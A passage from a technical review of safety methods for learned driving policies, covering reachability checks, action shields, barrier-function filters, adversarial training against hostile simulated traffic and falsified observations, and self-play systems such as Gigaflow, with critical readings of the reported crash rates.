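Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this kind of guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. *SanDRA* (2025) puts reachable-set checks around a large language model that makes driving decisions. SanDRA uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out decisions that would break traffic rules, and the full range of legal movements to rule out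 collisions. Its guarantee also covers only behaviour that fits the assumed rules and models.

Calculating which states are safe is harder near the limits of a car's handling. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) estimates the safe states from a large set of extreme-driving data and uses the estimate as a constraint while training a policy. The resulting policies were safer than policies trained to account only for immediate danger. But a learned estimate can be wrong, so the method helps with training but doesn't prove that the car is safe. The paper leaves moving obstacles, grip that varies along the road and errors in the car's estimate of its own motion to future work.

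### Filtering the policy's actions

A filter can also correct the policy one action at a time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) describes three ways to do this. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose and substitutes a safe action if the chosen one is unsafe. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s² but only braking at 1 m/s² or harder is safe, projection brakes at 1 m/s², whereas a simple replacement rule might brake at 6 m/s² and prevent the car from making progress.

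Such filters are often called shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to build one from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. Software calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. In a small grid world with slippery ground beside lava, shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% kept the agent away from the edge, with only a few violations during training. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout.

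A car in traffic has far too many states for a table like that, so driving shields need simpler models. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes its shields as the first for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. In the CARLA simulator, it tests shields that allow for delayed observations. A car at 20 m/s moves four metres during a 0.2-second delay, so a shield that ignored the delay would be using an outdated measurement of the gap.

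For continuous actions such as steering angles, safety filters often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For a following car, h could be the actual gap minus the minimum distance. The filter permits only actions that reduce h by no more than a fixed fraction at each step, say 10%. If h is 10 metres, it can shrink by at most one metre in the next step and 0.9 metres in the one after, so it can approach zero but never pass it. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action nearest to the policy's choice.

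The method fails if no permitted action exists, for instance when the car would have to brake harder than it can. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports such failures. The researchers trained 30 policies with three kinds of safety reward. Without a filter, the policies whose reward used time to collision still had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 1.27 on an unseen one. The researchers placed several filters around unsafe policies without retraining them. Only the filters that relied on a backup manoeuvre prevented every collision on both maps. The other filters had to relax their safety constraint in 18–59% of steps, and every collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution.

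### Adding a safety layer to robust training

The safety layers described so far leave the learned policy as it is. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) combines a safety layer with adversarial training. Its policy has five actions: hold course, accelerate, brake, change lane left, or change lane right. During training, an adversary disturbs the policy's observations to change its decision as much as possible. The adversary also disturbs the dynamics, but the formulas represent this as a probability distribution over the five actions, which resembles commands going wrong more than a loss of grip. The safety layer, a mask based on RSS, blocks actions that would bring the car too close to another vehicle.

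He and colleagues trained the policy in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a highway with normal traffic. They tested it in light, normal and heavy traffic, with and without attacks on its observations, and recorded no collisions. In normal traffic, attacks raised the number of collisions by about 583% for ordinary proximal policy optimisation and by about 6% for a rival algorithm that had also trained against disturbed observations. The smaller increase suggests that adversarial training provides most of the resistance to attacks. The rival algorithm still had some collisions, so the mask probably explains why He and colleagues' policy had none.

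But the mask is weaker than the RSS rule it comes from. When the car in front is too close, it forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. When the car behind is too close, it forbids braking. If both are too close and vehicles block both neighbouring lanes, the only action left is to hold the current speed, even if the car in front is stopping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their rules to avoid a very similar contradiction. The brake action always slows the car at 2 m/s². In the earlier example, braking that gently would require a gap of 95.5 metres instead of 22, so a mask that assumed harder braking would allow gaps too short for the car to stop in time.

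A test on a small real vehicle adds little evidence about collisions because there were no obstacles. The vehicle had to drive straight across a space of 8 by 8 metres while an adversary disturbed its observations. All five copies of the new policy kept going straight, while several rival policies turned, which shows some resistance to false observations. The paper's title includes the words "safety guarantees", but He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future research.

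### Perception errors and illegal moves

All these proofs depend on a correct list of objects and distances. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad sensor readings always has some probability, however small, of causing a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent systems should detect each object, so that both rarely miss it at once. If each misses one object in 30,000 independently, both miss the same object about once in 900 million. But if 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, such as fog, the rate is about one in three million. A planner can also allow for known uncertainty by enlarging the areas that obstacles might occupy, but this causes more interventions.

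Illegal behaviour is a harder problem. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other drivers may not follow its common-sense rules, but their own guarantee covers only legal moves. Their prediction method adjusts when individual road users misbehave, but it uses a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, which a person running into the road can easily exceed.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) argues that no method can ensure future safety without some assumptions about other vehicles, just as no policy can be safe against an unlimited uncertainty set. According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a car in dense traffic would have a collision every few seconds if every nearby driver were trying to hit it. This is a convincing reason to make assumptions, but it doesn't establish which ones are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators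 to decide, and standards now address the question. A proof that the other driver broke the law may also establish who is liable without making the passengers any safer.

### Caution that blocks traffic

Stricter assumptions reduce the traffic a road can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps the minimum distance at 20 m/s, one lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour when that distance is 22 metres and about 340 when it is 206 metres. Strict assumptions about hidden road users also hold up traffic. Koopman and colleagues remark that treating every parked car as if a child were about to run out from behind it would cause permanent gridlock.

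*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler emergency stop takes longer, so the program must predict further ahead and the areas that others might occupy become larger. The study uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise, which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 3.5 seconds, compared with about seven seconds at 2 m/s².

Some evidence suggests that safety rules can work without interfering much with normal driving. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four 17 km trips near Munich and calculated afterwards when their program would have intervened. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). About half of the failures were justified, most often because the driver was following too closely. Most of the false alarms arose because the program lacked right-of-way rules. The longest would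 have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The researchers think passengers wouldn't immediately notice, but from 50 km/h this would mean braking at about 2.4 m/s², harder than most drivers normally brake.

A safety layer can also improve traffic flow if the learned policy drives badly enough without it. In the 2026 tests of barrier functions, the filters that prevented all collisions raised throughput from 0.87 vehicles per second to between 1.18 and 1.21, because more vehicles reached their exits. The improvement would be smaller for a policy that already drove safely.

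A less obvious drawback of using the layer during training is that the policy may get little practice in the situations the layer prevents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists it as an advantage that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. But if unexpected ice makes the layer's braking assumption false, a policy trained this way may be no better prepared than the layer.

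## Simulator experiments: training against hostile traffic

Adversarial training does the opposite of a safety layer by deliberately exposing the policy to danger during training. It adds an adversary that controls part of the policy's surroundings and earns a reward when the policy does badly. The two train in turns. First, the adversary stays fixed while the policy drives many simulated scenes and learns to handle the disturbances. Then the policy stays fixed while the adversary searches for disturbances that defeat it. The adversary plays the role of nature in the robust Bellman equation, but it only has to find bad cases, not check every possible one.

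Training the adversary and the policy in alternation can produce a cycle. Suppose the adversary learns to cut in from the left and the policy adapts by monitoring the left lane. The adversary then switches to the right, and the policy adapts again. By the time the adversary returns to the left, the policy may no longer handle that manoeuvre, in which case each version of the policy can handle the latest adversary without any version handling cut-ins from both sides.

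In 2017 Pinto, Davidson, Sukthankar and Gupta introduced this scheme as robust adversarial reinforcement learning, using an adversary that applied forces to unbalance simulated robots. A year later Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer tried it on a driving task. They compared it with neural fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against a mixture of its opponent's past strategies, partly to avoid such circles. They also tried a semi-competitive game, in which the adversary's reward was not the exact opposite of the policy's. This adversary produced more meaningful disturbances than a purely hostile one, and the policy trained against it drove better. Researchers still disagree about how hostile an adversary should be.

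### How ADV-0 builds a hostile scene

Robust training needs plausible bad cases. ADV-0, whose theoretical bound proved too loose to be useful, builds them from recorded traffic. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, it loads scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into the MetaDrive driving simulator. For each scene, a generator trained on recorded drives produces several possible paths for a hostile vehicle.

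The program then estimates the policy's return against each path. A full simulation of every candidate would take too long, so the program lays each path over the policy's own recent paths through the same scene and works out progress and collisions by geometry. It chooses path k for training with probability:

P(k) = exp(−J_k / τ) / Σ exp(−J_j / τ)

J_k is the estimated return against path k, the sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three paths have estimated returns of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the program chooses them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. At 5.0, it chooses each about a third of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that it chooses the first path approaches 100%.

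The generator also learns. The program pairs candidate paths from the same scene if their estimated returns differ by more than 5 and the paths themselves differ by more than two metres. Each update raises the probability of the more harmful path relative to the less harmful one. The update measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the original generator, which discourages the generator from drifting far from recorded traffic. Because the policy keeps changing, the program draws and ranks new pairs throughout training.

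In theory, the best adversary under this penalty gives each path a probability proportional to its probability in ordinary traffic multiplied by exp(−J/τ). For example, suppose another car has three possible paths. In ordinary traffic it keeps its lane 99% of the time, giving the policy a return of 50. It cuts in 1% of the time, for a return of 30, and swerves head-on into the policy's car one time in a million, for a return of 0. At a temperature of 5, the adversary cuts in about 35% of the time and swerves head-on about 1.4% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it swerves head-on 99.7% of the time. The penalty therefore keeps traffic plausible only if the temperature is high enough relative to the rewards.

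A short list of candidates gives some further protection, because the program can choose only from paths that the generator has proposed. If the generator proposes 32 paths, the number the researchers used when checking their estimates, a one-in-a-million swerve appears in only about one list in 31,000.

The geometric estimates also have to be accurate enough to rank the candidates. They were checked against 12,800 full simulations in which the policy could react. The path with the lowest estimate was the worst of its 32 in 61% of cases. The policy's return averaged 29.9 with the paths chosen this way, 43.2 with paths drawn at random and 27.6 with the true worst paths.

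### Crash rates with and without an adversary

The main experiment trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), running each algorithm five times and changing only the random seed. It then tested the policies in five environments. One replayed recorded traffic unchanged, and the other four each added hostile vehicles from a different source: ADV-0, a rule-based adversary, a generator called SAGE, and CAT, a training method that Zhang, Peng, Li and Zhou published in 2023. CAT also chooses among generated paths, but it selects for likely collisions instead of low returns, and its generator doesn't learn from the policy's failures.

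The table gives the percentage of test scenes that ended in a crash, averaged over the six algorithms.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Rule-based adversary | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
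| ADV-0, learning generator | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

ADV-0 with a learning generator reduced the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training without an adversary, and by about a seventh compared with CAT. Its policies also completed 71% of the average route, compared with 64% for policies trained without an adversary, so the lower crash rate didn't come from completing less of the route.

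Crash rates also fell on recorded traffic, from 20.9% for the policy trained only on recordings to 15.9% for the one trained with hostile variations. The researchers' explanation is that a policy trained only on recordings overfits to the details of a limited set of scenes, while hostile variations make it learn something more general. In their tests, the gap between training and test performance narrowed when the generator learned.

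ADV-0 had a lower average crash rate than CAT with all six algorithms, by between 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points. The crash rate of a single algorithm typically varied by two or three points from seed to seed, so a four-point gap for one algorithm would be weak evidence, but a consistent advantage across all six is unlikely to be luck.

The evidence for letting the generator learn is weaker. Letting it learn reduced the average crash rate by 1.8 percentage points, and more than half of that came from one algorithm, TD3, where the rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. With GRPO, the group-relative algorithm that Rivian planned to use, the rate fell only from 23.7% to 23.5%. On recorded traffic, TD3 policies crashed more often when the generator learned (18.7%) than when it stayed fixed (16.0%). Training also took longer when the generator learned. A run of a million steps took 5.9 hours on two graphics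 processors, compared with 4.5 hours with a fixed generator and 4.0 hours for CAT.

Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the average crash rates of two planners that had learned by imitation, from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. Both became slightly worse at holding the target speed of 10 m/s, which the researchers attributed to more cautious driving.

### Why the worst path makes poor practice

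Although the aim is worst-case robustness, training on the single most harmful path every time, by setting the temperature close to zero, produced a worse policy than training at 0.1. A temperature of 5.0 was also worse. At that setting the choice of path is nearly random, and training amounts to little more than domain randomisation.

They suggest that an overly aggressive adversary probably overwhelms the policy early in training. This is plausible, because an algorithm such as PPO learns from actions that turn out better or worse than expected. If a car is going to crash whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, all three actions score about the same, so the policy learns almost nothing from the scene. It learns much more from a scene in which early braking avoids the crash.

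Errors in the estimates may also contribute. The path with the lowest estimate is often not the worst one, and a program that always takes it will repeat the same mistake each time the scene recurs. Softening the choice spreads the practice over several dangerous paths.

It is still a little puzzling that a temperature of 0.1 counts as soft, because estimated returns often differ by 5 or more, and a gap of 5 then gives odds of e⁵⁰ to one. Unless the program rescales the estimates first, the choice at 0.1 would differ from always choosing the worst path only when two paths had nearly equal estimates. The result is good evidence against always choosing the worst path, but engineers couldn't reuse 0.1 in a system with different rewards.

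The results for the rule-based adversary support the same conclusion. In a comparison of the adversaries purely as attackers, it made a trained PPO policy crash in 69.6% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0. Yet policies trained against it had a higher average crash rate than those trained against ADV-0, 28.7% compared with 24.0%. The comparison isn't exact, because the rule-based adversary caused far fewer crashes in the training study, which suggests that study used a milder version.

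None of these experiments directly tests whether a perfect driver could have avoided a crash. But policies trained with ADV-0 and a safety-constrained version of PPO (one of the six algorithms) crashed in 26% of the scenes that ADV-0 built against them, so a crash was unavoidable in at most about a quarter of those scenes.

Hostile traffic that a car can survive may still be unrealistic. ADV-0 sets the hostile vehicle's path before the drive begins, so the vehicle follows it even if the policy's car brakes right in front, where most real drivers would brake too. ADV-0's chosen paths are somewhat less natural than random paths from the original generator, scoring 11.4 against 9.8 on the paper's own realism measure, where lower is better. A score like this can't show whether real drivers would drive the same way.

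### Attacks on what the car observes

An adversary can also falsify the policy's observations instead of changing the traffic. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a policy called IGCARL against such an adversary. The task is a left turn across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. The policy receives the car's own speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only acceleration. Each attempt lasts at most 30 steps.

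The adversary first picks a target acceleration for the car, such as speeding up when it should wait. It then uses the policy's own network to compute a small change to the observation that pushes the policy towards that acceleration, without altering any number by more than ε. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it can plan a series of small changes that lead to a crash several steps later.

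IGCARL trains its policy under two constraints. The policy's response to a falsified observation must stay close to its response to the true one. When the observation is true, the policy's action must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary. IGCARL includes the second constraint because a policy trained on false observations can start to treat true ones as false.

Without attacks, IGCARL completed every turn. Under attack with ε at 0.05, it completed 87.2% of turns and crashed in 12.8%. The next-best method, DARRL, completed 68.2%. DARRL is an earlier method from He, Huang and Lv, who also built the RSS mask described above. Fan and colleagues report IGCARL's gain over DARRL as 27.9%, which is a relative figure; the difference is 19 percentage points. PPO also completed every turn without attacks, but only 1% under the same attack.

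Under the smallest attack (ε = 0.01), IGCARL had a success rate of 96.0%, slightly below DARRL's 97.4% and the 99.2% of SAC, an ordinary algorithm with no defence. The constraints seem to help only against fairly large attacks.

IGCARL crashed more often with an attack limit of 0.03 (25.5%) than with 0.05 (12.8%), and so did DARRL. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.05 can also make any change allowed at 0.03, so the best attack at 0.05 can't be weaker against the same policy. If the researchers tested the same policies at both limits, their adversary must have missed stronger attacks at 0.05, and 12.8% understates the worst-case crash rate. If they trained separate policies for each limit, training against larger attacks may have made the policies more robust.

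*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) comes from largely the same group and uses the same left turn. Wei, Fan and colleagues argue that real danger is concentrated in a few moments, so their adversary can attack at no more than five steps and must learn when to do so. Because this leaves few attacked steps to learn from, their method, CARRL, stores them separately and draws half of every training batch from them. It also requires the policy to respond similarly to true and false observations, but only at the attacked steps.

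With ε at 0.05, CARRL crashed in 4.4% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for the best competing method, a version of SAC with a safety constraint. At 0.07, CARRL's crash rate rose to 38.7% and the SAC version's to 61.3%. A policy that rarely crashes at one attack size can therefore crash often at a slightly larger one. Neither study gives ε in physical units. If the program divides distances by the 200-metre sensing range in the CARRL study, 0.05 corresponds to an error of 10 metres and 0.07 to 14 metres.

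CARRL also drives more slowly. Without attacks, it averaged 10.98 m/s, about 15% below PPO's 12.97 m/s, although both completed every turn. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for caution. The trade-off looks worse in another of their tests, where the adversary could attack at every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8 percentage points lower than that of a version trained against constant attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5 points lower. The share of attempts in which the car neither crashed nor finished the turn was therefore about 33 points higher. This resembles the car that stops before the bend because its uncertainty set is too wide.

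The version trained against constant attacks did much worse than CARRL in tests without attacks. The researchers attribute this to too few true observations in its training. This is the best evidence from the two studies that an adversary should limit its attacks, and it agrees with ADV-0's results on temperature.

The numbers from the two studies can't be combined. Without attacks, DARRL completed 98.5% of turns in the first study and 81.7% in the second. With ε at 0.05, DARRL completed 68% in the first study, where the adversary could attack at every step, but 42% in the second, where it could attack at only five steps. Something other than the attacks must differ, perhaps the traffic model or the training. The later study doesn't test IGCARL, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better.

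Both studies also give the attacker full access to the policy's network and let it change every number in the observation. A hacker would rarely have that much control, and the errors that fog introduces aren't designed to cause a crash. Success against such attacks suggests that a policy tolerates errors in general, and IGCARL's actions did change little under random noise. Disturbing the car's commands instead is closer to the problem of poor grip, and researchers have used adversaries that do this to prepare policies for snow.

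### Should the adversary aim only for crashes?

ADV-0's adversary tries to lower the policy's whole return, which makes training a zero-sum game (the two sides have exactly opposite aims), apart from the plausibility penalty. The other two studies reject this setup. Fan and colleagues argue that because a driving reward also includes speed and comfort, an adversary could waste its effort on making the car slow or uncomfortable, so they reward theirs only for collisions.

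Their concern makes sense given the reward they use. At each step, the policy's reward is its speed as a fraction of the 15 m/s maximum, minus 1 if it collides. A car that stands still for all 30 steps forgoes up to 30 in reward. One that drives at full speed and crashes halfway through loses about 16, even if the crash ends the attempt. A zero-sum adversary would therefore gain more by keeping the car waiting at the junction than by causing a crash.

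ADV-0's experiments had the opposite result. An adversary that targeted only collisions caused crashes in 57% of scenes, compared with 51% for one that minimised the return. But the return-minimising adversary also caused other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, in 21% of scenes, compared with 8% for the collision-only adversary. The adversary that caused more crashes again produced worse driving policies. When collisions alone were used to rank paths for the generator's training, the resulting policies crashed in 27.0% of test scenes instead of 24.0%.

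The size of the crash penalty may explain the disagreement. ADV-0's reward penalises crashes heavily, so an adversary that lowers the return will also cause many crashes, which it might not do if the penalty were light. ADV-0 has the stronger evidence because it compares the two aims within one method. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues trained their policy against a zero-sum version of their adversary, so their good results could come from the constraints or the way they store data.

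### Overfitting to one adversary

Policies trained with ADV-0 seem to have learned more than how to handle the adversary they trained against. They crashed in 27.1% of CAT's scenes, while CAT-trained policies crashed in 31.3%. They also did better against the rule-based adversary than policies that had trained against it.

Training against an adversary that stops learning can make a policy crash more often than training with no adversary. In a test with TD3, the researchers trained a generator of hostile scenes against the initial policy and then froze it. Policies trained with this generator crashed in 37.8% of scenes, compared with 34.4% for policies trained without an adversary and 25.5% for policies trained with a generator that kept learning. The experiment used only one algorithm, but it suggests that engineers can't build a library of hostile scenes once and rely on it for the rest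 of training.

The five test environments are also similar. They use the same simulator and source of recordings and differ only in traffic. Some of ADV-0's researchers also developed SAGE. Good results across all five are little evidence of how a vehicle would handle a fallen tree or an icy road.

Rare events that really happened are a better test of generality. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* selects recorded scenes with very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths. When other cars could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% with no adversary. They spent 34% of the time in situations where only braking harder than 6 m/s² would prevent a crash, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% with no adversary.

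These results support the claim that the benefit extends beyond invented traffic. But a near miss here means coming dangerously close without a collision, and the study gives no crash rates for these scenes. A policy could in principle reduce its near misses by turning some of them into crashes, although the improvement in the braking measure makes that less likely.

### Crash rates that no road could accept

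Policies trained with ADV-0's learning generator still crashed in an average of 15.9% of scenes with ordinary recorded traffic across the six algorithms, and in 12.7% with the best algorithm. Scenes in this dataset usually last about nine seconds, so both rates amount to roughly one crash per minute of driving. The scenes may be busier than typical driving, but no plausible adjustment for that would bring the rate near an ordinary driver's.

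Some of these crashes are probably caused by the test itself, because recorded cars don't react when the policy slows down. A standard rule-based driver, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, crashed in 19% of recorded scenes. This suggests that the scenes are hard for any driver that departs from the recording, and that the differences between training methods are more informative than the absolute crash rates.

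The policies were also trained only briefly. ADV-0's standard run lasted a million steps, while the Tartu policy's 630 years of driving, at ten steps a second, come to about 200 billion, or 200,000 times as many. Hostile traffic may help a briefly trained policy mainly by making its training more varied, and a policy with far more training might already have had most of that variety. The study can't rule this out, because none of its policies were trained long enough for crashes in ordinary traffic to become rare.

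## Simulator experiments: cars that learn among copies of themselves

Self-play provides the long training that the ADV-0 experiments lacked. Copies of one policy drive most or all of the vehicles in the simulator, so they all gather experience for the same network, and the traffic reacts to what the ego vehicle does. Researchers don't have to program the other drivers or record them on real roads. The traffic also improves as the policy does, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes.

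Cars learn to merge and give way from a reward for reaching a destination and a penalty for crashing, with no separate reward for either behaviour. Suppose an accident blocks one of two lanes. A car in the blocked lane earns nothing more until it gets past, so it benefits from moving into any gap it can reach. Once its front is in the gap, the car behind it in the open lane can either brake and lose a second or two or carry on and take the crash penalty, so braking is the better choice. The same network practises both roles over millions of such encounters and learns to judge from another car's position and speed which will go first.

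### Conventions that only copies share

Self-play became famous through games such as chess and Go. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of its successes came in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum, meaning that drivers' interests partly coincide. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well on average against any other, so self-play is a way to prepare for the worst case. Driving offers no such guarantee, because the right move often depends on the other driver following the same convention.

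Suppose two cars arrive together at a gap wide enough for one. If one goes and the other waits, the first earns 10 and the second earns 8. If both wait, neither earns anything, and if both go, each loses 1,000. Any rule for who goes first will work as long as both cars follow it. Say the copies learn that the car on the left goes. They never crash into each other or get stuck. Then one of them meets a car from elsewhere that has learned that the car on the right goes. If the copy is on the left, both cars go and crash, and if it is on the right, both wait. More training among copies wouldn't help, because their rule produces no failures among themselves to learn from.

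### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, most of them at Apple, describe the largest published test of self-play for driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It would cost under $8,000 at their estimate of less than $5 per million km.

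One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. To vary the traffic, the program gives each road user random reward weights, which set how much it gains from progress and loses from a collision, a red light or harsh braking. Some drivers become cautious, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of its neighbours. A car therefore can't rely on other drivers to stop at a red light, so the training weakens conventions that work only among copies of the same network.

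Gigaflow also discards up to 80% of the recorded moments, because most driving is uneventful and the network soon predicts its outcome accurately. The program keeps the moments in which an action turned out much better or worse than expected.

The cars learn to merge in stages. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars leave their lanes and crash. After a billion, they avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through. Cars further left begin to merge at around five billion steps, and at 100 billion every car gets through reliably. In a second scene, three streams of traffic join without traffic lights, which the cars master only after about a trillion steps.

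In the best-known result, a fully trained Gigaflow car travelled more than 3 million km on average between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human drivers, who travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco on a broader count of crashes. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, and the researchers had set all the reward weights to favour safety. They had also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the cars make decisions more often than in training. The result shows that careful copies can drive together for a very long time, but it is little evidence of how a careful copy would fare among reckless drivers, including those Gigaflow itself can produce.

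The same policy's results in other simulators are more informative, because other programs controlled the traffic. In 44,097 short scenes based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. They considered about 104 others unavoidable, such as when a rule-based car swerved into the policy's car. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers less than 4,410 km, or at most about 880 km per avoidable collision. The scenes are busier than ordinary driving and their data contain errors, so this figure isn't an estimate of how the car would do on a road. It is still more than 3,000 times shorter than the distance between incidents when the policy drove among copies of itself.

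### What happens among strangers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a set of tests that measure how a policy copes with unfamiliar traffic. The tests use 1,000 scenes chosen at random from the Waymo recordings and another 1,000 highly interactive ones, selected to favour crossing paths, short times to collision and many nearby vehicles. In each scene the policy under test drives one car, and the researchers can choose from eight types of traffic.

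Policies in the main experiment learned by self-play for 100 billion agent steps, or about 320 years of driving. One policy had a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. When it drove among copies of itself, its at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout training. Among rule-based cars, the rate was about ten times higher and didn't improve steadily as training went on. The gap was even wider with a more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

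The rule-based cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from a car's own speed, its target speed and the distance to the car ahead. They stay in the middle of their lane and are in most ways easy to predict. But the formula ignores a car merging from the side until that car is in front, and cars trained among copies of themselves may have learned to expect more help from other cars. A tenfold increase from almost nothing can still be a low rate, so the ratio is better evidence that the skill didn't transfer than that the policy was dangerous. The lack of steady improvement is more troubling, because it suggests that longer training of this kind wouldn't solve the problem.

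BehaviorBench also scores each drive. A drive gets zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort, lane alignment and staying centred. The table shows average scores on the interactive scenes. "Rule-based planner" is PDM, which won a planning competition in 2023, and "imitation model" is SMART, which learned from recorded human driving.

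| Planner | Self-play copies | Rule-based cars | Imitation model | Recorded humans | Mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Imitation model | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 29.5 |
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 51.5 |
| Hybrid planner | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 56.7 |

The self-play policy's score falls by 22% when rule-based cars replace its copies. The rule-based planner and the imitation model lose about 17% in the same switch, but neither trained among those copies, so much of the fall must come from rule-based traffic being harder to get through. The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting than the scores. The self-play policy scores higher than the other two in every kind of traffic, largely because it drives assertively enough to reach its goal. On the randomly chosen scenes, however, where little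 negotiation is needed, the rule-based planner does better than the self-play policy.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained another policy with randomised reward weights, as Gigaflow does, and set it to an aggressive, a normal and a cautious style. Among rule-based cars, the aggressive style collided most often, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke dangerous situations. The difference is small and the explanation untested, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger safety weight always makes a car safer. Cautious cars also obstructed others. The rule-based planner scored 34.0 in aggressive traffic but only 16.5 in cautious traffic, where cars that kept yielding blocked its way.

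### Rules first, learning second

The hybrid planner in the table combines PDM with the self-play policy. PDM proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and scores each one, assuming that every other vehicle will hold its current velocity for four seconds. The car follows the best proposal unless every one would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, the planner simulates the self-play policy's top-ranked actions for one second each and picks the one that scores best.

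The hybrid reverses the simplex architecture, in which the learned policy normally drives and a simple controller takes over in danger. Here, simple rules handle routine traffic and the learned policy handles the cases they cannot. On the interactive scenes, the hybrid scored higher than the self-play policy alone in seven of the eight kinds of traffic and almost the same in the eighth, where the other cars were copies of that policy. On the random scenes, it had the best score in all eight.

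These gains are useful but don't guarantee safety. The one-second check assumes that other vehicles hold their velocity, so it can miss a driver who is about to brake or cut in. The planner also relies on the learned policy when a mistake is most likely to matter. The hybrid averaged less than 42 out of 100 with recorded humans around it.

### An attempt to reproduce Gigaflow

Sisask and colleagues built their Tartu policies to test whether Gigaflow's approach could lead to a car for real streets. They trained two networks, both about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One used a simpler design called Deep Sets and trained on the 630 years of driving mentioned earlier. The other was a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, and trained on only 57 years because it runs more slowly.

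On one CARLA benchmark, the two networks had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The Deep Sets policy completed 56% of the route on average. The transformer completed 84% but ran many more red lights.

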